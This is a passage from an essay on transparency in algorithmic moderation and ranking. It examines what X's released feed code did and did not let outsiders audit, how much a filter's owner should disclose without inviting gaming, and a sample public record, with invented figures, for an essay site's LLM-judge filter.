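EFF also wants human reviewers to decide appeals promptly and users to be able to add context. The essay site can do both. It can't follow EFF's recommendation that automation should help human moderators and not replace them, at least while it has one editor for a million stories a year. EFF shares some of Klonick's caution about government, and asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour particular views.

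### What outsiders could check at X

X, formerly Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026. PPC Land (2026) describes how the system works. For each post, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability *p*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

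score = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. Readers of the code could see which actions counted. They could also check that the system removed posts from blocked accounts and that a post's score didn't depend on which other posts the model was scoring at the time.

Outsiders couldn't check X's ranking, because the code it released left out the weights, which set how much each predicted action counts. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B has 5% and 3%. If the two actions count equally, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.08. If a reply is worth 27 reposts, as it was in the code Twitter released in 2023, B ranks higher, with 0.86 to A's 0.37. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X withheld the weights "for security reasons". The computer scientist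 John Thickstun told Engadget that the release gave a pretence of transparency but didn't allow an audit.

X also left out the trained model and its training data, which is a more important omission. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier code showed a preference for posts by X's owner, Elon Musk. Any such preference would now be inside the trained model, so reading the code would not reveal it. To detect it, researchers would have to run the model on posts that differ only in their author.

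X released much more that August, including the weights. Its head of product, Keith Coleman, said in an interview that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker (quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). X also began testing a page that shows people any labels that may be limiting the reach of their account or posts. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X started with randomly selected accounts at least a year old that had posted at least ten times in the past month.

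X still keeps secret the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because it says publishing them would help spammers and rule-breakers. A user may therefore be able to learn that a post has a label and how the label affects its reach, but be unable to check how Grok assessed the post, which matters most to someone who thinks the label is wrong.

Outsiders also need to know that X runs the code it publishes. PPC Land notes that the January code differed in some respects from the internal version. Specialists reviewed the August code before its release, but reading code doesn't prove that the live service uses it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk had promised in July that outside reviewers would check whether it does. Published weights can also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm.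 What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had changed the weights once since the 2023 release.

### How much to disclose

X has a serious reason for secrecy, because writers do learn to game a measure they know. But that reason doesn't apply equally to everything a site might disclose. The essay site can ask what would happen if every writer acted on a piece of information. Many stories would improve if writers knew that the site penalizes padding. But if they knew that the judge gives higher scores to stories with short paragraphs, they would just add more paragraph breaks. That preference for short paragraphs is a fault in the filter, and the site should fix it rather than keep it secret.

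Exact scores can help writers game the filter. A writer who learns that one version scored 0.57 and the next 0.59 can keep making small changes that raise the score. They learn much less from each attempt if they are told only that the text was "just below the pass mark". The site could limit resubmissions and give the exact score only during an appeal.

The site should publish error rates, the owner's name and the history of changes, because these would hardly help anyone cheat. It should keep the anchor stories and the judge's full instructions private, but let an independent auditor see them and run the filter on stories the auditor chooses. An auditor with similar access would have given Houston's teachers some protection without making the software public.

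### A one-page record

A writer, a new editor or an auditor should be able to find the main facts about a filter in one place. This is how the essay site's public record might look, with invented names and figures:

| Item | Entry on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Chooses which submitted stories and essays to publish. Not for school marks or for judging a writer's ability. Poems go straight to a reader. |
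| Owner | Hannah Okoye, editor, decides the standard and the cut-off. Tom Reyes, engineer, answers for the tests. |
| Standard | Rubric version 7: clarity, liveliness, a good ending, no padding. The criteria and examples are public. |
| Raters | The editor and six trained readers who apply the editor's guidelines. The editor gave the same verdict on 92 of 100 repeated stories. |
| Scoring model | LLM judge, fixed at the version of 14 September 2026. English only. |
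| Cut-off | 0.60. The editor treats rejecting a good story as four times as bad as publishing a poor one. |
| Measured errors | In November, the filter rejected 56,000 stories and published 24,000. The editor read 600 of the rejected stories and liked 30 (5%), and read 400 of the published ones and disliked 100 (25%). From these samples, we estimate that the filter rejects 13% of good stories and publishes 10% of poor ones. |
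| Known faults | Six of the 30 good stories it rejected had dialogue without quotation marks. In a separate test, it rejected 9 of 40 good stories in dialect. |
| Change log | 14 September: new model version, approved by the editor after reading 200 changed verdicts. 12 October: "no padding" now allows repetition that a later line depends on, following an appeal about a story set in a hotel. We rescored 2,300 rejected stories and published 140. |
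| Appeal route | Reply to the rejection email within six months and say what the filter missed. The deputy editor reads the whole story within 14 days and can publish it. In November, 1,120 writers appealed and 112 succeeded. |
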